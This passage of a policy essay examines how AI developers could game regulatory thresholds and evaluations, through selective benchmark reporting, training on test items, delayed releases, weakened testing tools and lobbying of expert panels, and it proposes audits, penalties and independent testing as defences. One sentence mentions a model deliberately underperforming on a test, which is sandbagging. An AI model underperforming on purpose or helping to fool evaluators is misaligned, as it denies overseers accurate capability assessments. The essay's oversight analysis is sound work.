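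Households can also game a score without an official's help. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a sizeable cluster of households at a benefit cut-off in Georgia and attributed it to the households' own behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning them by 16 percent in a later survey.

AI developers are more like Colombia's officials, because they often test their own models. But a cluster of scores just below an AI threshold would be much harder to detect, because a regulator may see only a few frontier models a year, whereas Colombia had a huge number of scores to examine.

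### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it is for people to fake different features. Many lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to using apps that analyse how people use their phones. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they offered money to participants who appeared to have a particular trait.

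The app recorded more than 1,000 features. In some weeks, it offered no reward for changing them, which showed how people normally behaved. In others, it paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to a limit. The researchers had also held focus groups to find the best ways to fake each feature, and they discussed these methods with participants.

Some features were far easier to change than others. Each extra cent offered per text raised the weekly number of texts by about 24.5, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to fake than incoming ones, as were simple features, such as average call length, compared with complicated ones, such as how much call length varied.

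People also differed in how easily they could game the system. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. A rule's author could subtract the effect if everyone inflated their score by the same amount, but when some people inflate theirs more than others, the rule starts to measure skill at gaming.

The researchers then chose weights that would predict well after people had responded to them. In their model, the effort needed to fake a feature rises with the square of the change, so a person increases the feature by w/c, where w is its weight in the rule and c is how hard it is to fake. This adds w × w/c, or w²/c, to the person's score. Halving a feature's weight therefore cuts this distortion to a quarter. Splitting a weight of 1 equally among four features that are equally hard to fake gives a total distortion of 4 × (1/4)²/c, a quarter of the distortion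 with one feature.

In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants received more information about the rule than others. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of standard methods by about 23 percent on average, but that of the new method by only about 8 percent.

The rules predicted poorly even without gaming. The three-feature versions explained less than 2 percent of the variation in income and less than 1 percent of the variation in intelligence scores. The participants also had only a week to respond to each challenge and a small reward for succeeding. An AI company has more time, more money at stake and a staff of engineers, so the loss from disclosure could be much larger than 8 percent in AI.

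### Benchmark scores that are too high

AI companies have an incentive to score high on public benchmarks, because high scores attract customers and investors. They have the opposite incentive on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score may trigger expensive safeguards. Most of the evidence so far concerns scores that are too high.

A developer can raise its score by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it privately tests ten equally capable versions of a model, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer submits only the best result to a public leaderboard, the published score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. All ten scores are genuine, but outsiders can't correct for the selection unless they know how many versions the developer tried. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether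 a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

Companies can also train specifically for a benchmark. Epoch AI reports that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems in the AI Digest survey. Training for such problems may improve a model's programming in general or mostly its performance on this benchmark, and the score alone doesn't show which.

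In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and argued that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set.

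The audit may help explain why the best score in the survey was only 80.9 percent. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were responsible, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. If models failed all 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. However, Epoch AI also found that the models it had run had together solved 87 percent of the problems, so some models must have passed faulty tests. They could have remembered the official solution from training or happened to write the solution the test required.

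OpenAI wasn't a neutral auditor, because its competitor Anthropic often put this benchmark first when announcing new models. But the audit shows that a single score can be too low because of faulty tests and too high because of leaked problems, so a forecaster can't fix it with a simple correction.

Leaks don't always have a clear effect. Zhang and colleagues looked for one in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released afterwards could have seen the problems in training. The researchers compared each model's AIME score with its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems that had been public before any of the models came out. They fitted

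logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the competition, otherwise 0)

where the logit is another name for the log-odds. If developers had trained on the competition problems, γ should be positive, because newer models would do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores implied.

A test of 90 models found a positive γ that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is no clear sign of inflated scores, but modest inflation remains possible. A γ of 0.3, for instance, would raise a score of 50 percent to about 57. The test could also miss a leak that raised scores on both the competition problems and MATH-500. Even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because newer training methods might help more with competition problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500.

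### Danger scores that are too low

There is much less evidence that companies keep scores low to avoid attention. Epoch AI suspects that respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated companies' reluctance to publish high scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's incentive to underreport biological risk. This suggests that companies were willing to report dangerous capabilities, but no law imposed duties on them for a high Cybench score, and they may behave differently when one does.

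There seems to be no published evidence that a developer has kept a model just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid legal duties. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers often keep compute figures private, and outside estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two are too imprecise to show whether a model is just below a threshold or just above it. Even when a model is known to be just below, the developer may have chosen that size for ordinary reasons, such as making it cheaper to run.

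A developer could sometimes stay just below a compute threshold while losing little capability. In the earlier invented example, each tenfold increase in compute added 20 points to a hacking score. Cutting a training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below the EU's threshold would then reduce the score by only about 2 points. A developer that had planned to use 10²⁶ FLOP would lose about 20 points.

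A model might also deliberately underperform on a test without its developer wanting it to, which would make its score too low.

### Which features are easiest to fake?

The Kenyan experiment suggests choosing features partly by how hard they are to fake. No comparable measurements exist for AI, so the ranking below, from easiest to hardest to fake, is a rough judgement.

| Feature | How a developer could fake it | Likely cost |
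|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | include tests that give the desired result and leave out others | almost nothing, if the developer chooses |
| Release date | hold back a finished model | lost sales, though staff can still use the model |
| Public test | train on the answers to raise the score, or use poor tools to lower it | low in either direction |
| Private test | practise on similar tasks to raise the score, or give testers a restricted model to lower it | higher for raising the score, but low for lowering it if the developer controls access |
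| Training compute | misreport it, or use methods that the threshold doesn't count | low near the threshold and high far from it, if someone can check the records |

Keeping test items secret helps much more against inflated scores than against artificially low ones, because a developer needs to know something about the questions to prepare a model for them but can make a model do badly without seeing any. For a test of dangerous capabilities, secrecy matters less than whether the testers control the tools, the computing budget and the version of the model.

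Training compute is relatively hard to fake but is a poor measure of danger, while test scores are more informative but easier to fake. A regulator could test how easily each feature can be faked by paying engineers to lower a model's score without reducing what it can do, and recording the time and money they needed. It could then give less weight to the features that were easy to fake.

The rate-of-progress rule proposed by Anterola and colleagues relies on three of the features that are easiest for developers to change: benchmark scores, the choice of benchmarks and release dates. It triggers when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the baseline, which in their example means at least 81.8 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. If it had gained 31, its rate would have been 84.4 points a year,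 or 5.16 times the baseline, and the rule would have triggered. Anthropic could then have avoided the trigger by releasing the model five days later, which would have lowered the ratio to 4.98. With a gain of 40 points, it would have needed to delay the release by 45 days.

Anterola and colleagues recognise that companies could delay a release for this reason, and say external audits may then be needed. They would prefer to use the date when a model finishes training or becomes available inside the company. That makes sense because the rule is about AI speeding up research, and a company can use an unreleased model for research. But outsiders often don't know those dates.

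Developers could also game the baseline, which comes from the 16-point difference between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with better tools and it scored 2 points higher, the baseline would rise from 16.4 to 18.4 points a year. A new model released after 134 days would then have to gain about 34 points to trigger the rule, instead of 30. The retest might be reasonable, so the rule should state in advance which scores it uses and how testers obtained them.

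Developers may gain less than expected from choosing convenient benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence from Ho and colleagues that the index's growth rate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks it includes. But that evidence concerns past benchmarks, and someone will have to add new ones as models reach top scores on the old ones. An independent organisation should choose them, because a company could otherwise pick benchmarks on which its newest model does badly.

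### Defences, and what secrecy costs

Using several features can reduce gaming, as the formula from the Kenyan study shows, but only if a developer has to fake each one separately. In the rule for Model K, the hacking score and the time horizon both depend on the tools the model has during testing. A developer could lower both at once by testing with poor tools, so the second feature would add little protection. Adding training compute would help more, because changing the tools doesn't affect it.

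Audits make gaming riskier. If an audit catches it with probability q and the penalty is F, the developer's condition changes to

b × m > c + q × F

In the 18-month example, gaming the rule saved $36 million and cost $15 million, for a profit of $21 million. If an audit has a 30 percent chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $70 million to make gaming unprofitable on average. The penalty can be smaller if the audit is more likely to catch it.

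Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, since these usually depend on individually negotiated contracts. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosing financial relationships, standardising contracts so companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

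Faster revision also helps, because it gives developers less time to benefit from the work of gaming a rule. But the earlier example shows that developers can keep responding to each revision, so the rule never settles. Björkegren and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where periodically refitting a rule could work badly, settle slowly or never settle. Fast revision is most useful when it replaces a feature that developers have learned to fake.

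Another option is to keep the whole rule secret, which Björkegren and colleagues describe as common in industry. Hardt and colleagues argue that this isn't robust, because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. If a secret threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100, a developer that can choose which scores to submit can find it in at most seven submissions by halving the range each time. A company that releases two models a year would need longer, though it might learn from other companies' results.

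Secrecy also makes the regulator less accountable. A developer can't show that officials misapplied a rule it has never seen, and the public can't tell whether officials made an exception for a favoured company. Readers of METR's study of Anthropic faced a similar problem because parts of it were redacted. Some laws also restrict secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

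A regulator could avoid much of this by publishing the features, weights and threshold and keeping only the current test items secret. It could publish old items after replacing them, so that outsiders could check past scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish summaries or redacted reports and give full ones to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the full report can check the conclusion, but the public still has to trust the regulator.

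### Developers can influence panels too

A panel has no published formula, so a developer may not know what would change its forecast. But people can manipulate an assessment without knowing its formula. Before Colombia's officials received the poverty formula, some politicians were already timing household interviews around local elections. A company could similarly choose when a panel meets or which version of a model it considers.

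Lobbying can have a large effect on a small panel. The five experts who forecast Model K's chance of completing the simulated attack gave 5, 40, 55, 60 and 65 percent, with a median of 55. If the developer persuades the expert who said 60 to say 0, the median falls to 40. If it also persuades the expert who said 65 to say 0, the median falls to 5. In a panel of 25, with five experts giving each of the original answers, two such changes would leave the median at 55. A larger panel is therefore harder to influence, provided its members don't all depend on the same company for funding or access.

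Even a large panel can't average out the effect of selected evidence. If a company runs ten equally good tests and shows the panel only the lowest score, every member starts with a figure that is too low, by about 4.6 points on average if the random error is the same as in the leaderboard example. Delphi's anonymous rounds don't correct this, because the experts are all discussing the same misleading briefing. They may become more confident as their estimates converge.

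An organiser can ask the company to register its tests in advance and disclose every result, including failed runs. It can also let the panel request further tests and have someone outside the company write the briefing. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would suit panels too, especially disclosure of financial interests. Publishing each expert's reasoning would make undue influence easier to spot, but developers would also learn which evidence the panel finds most persuasive.
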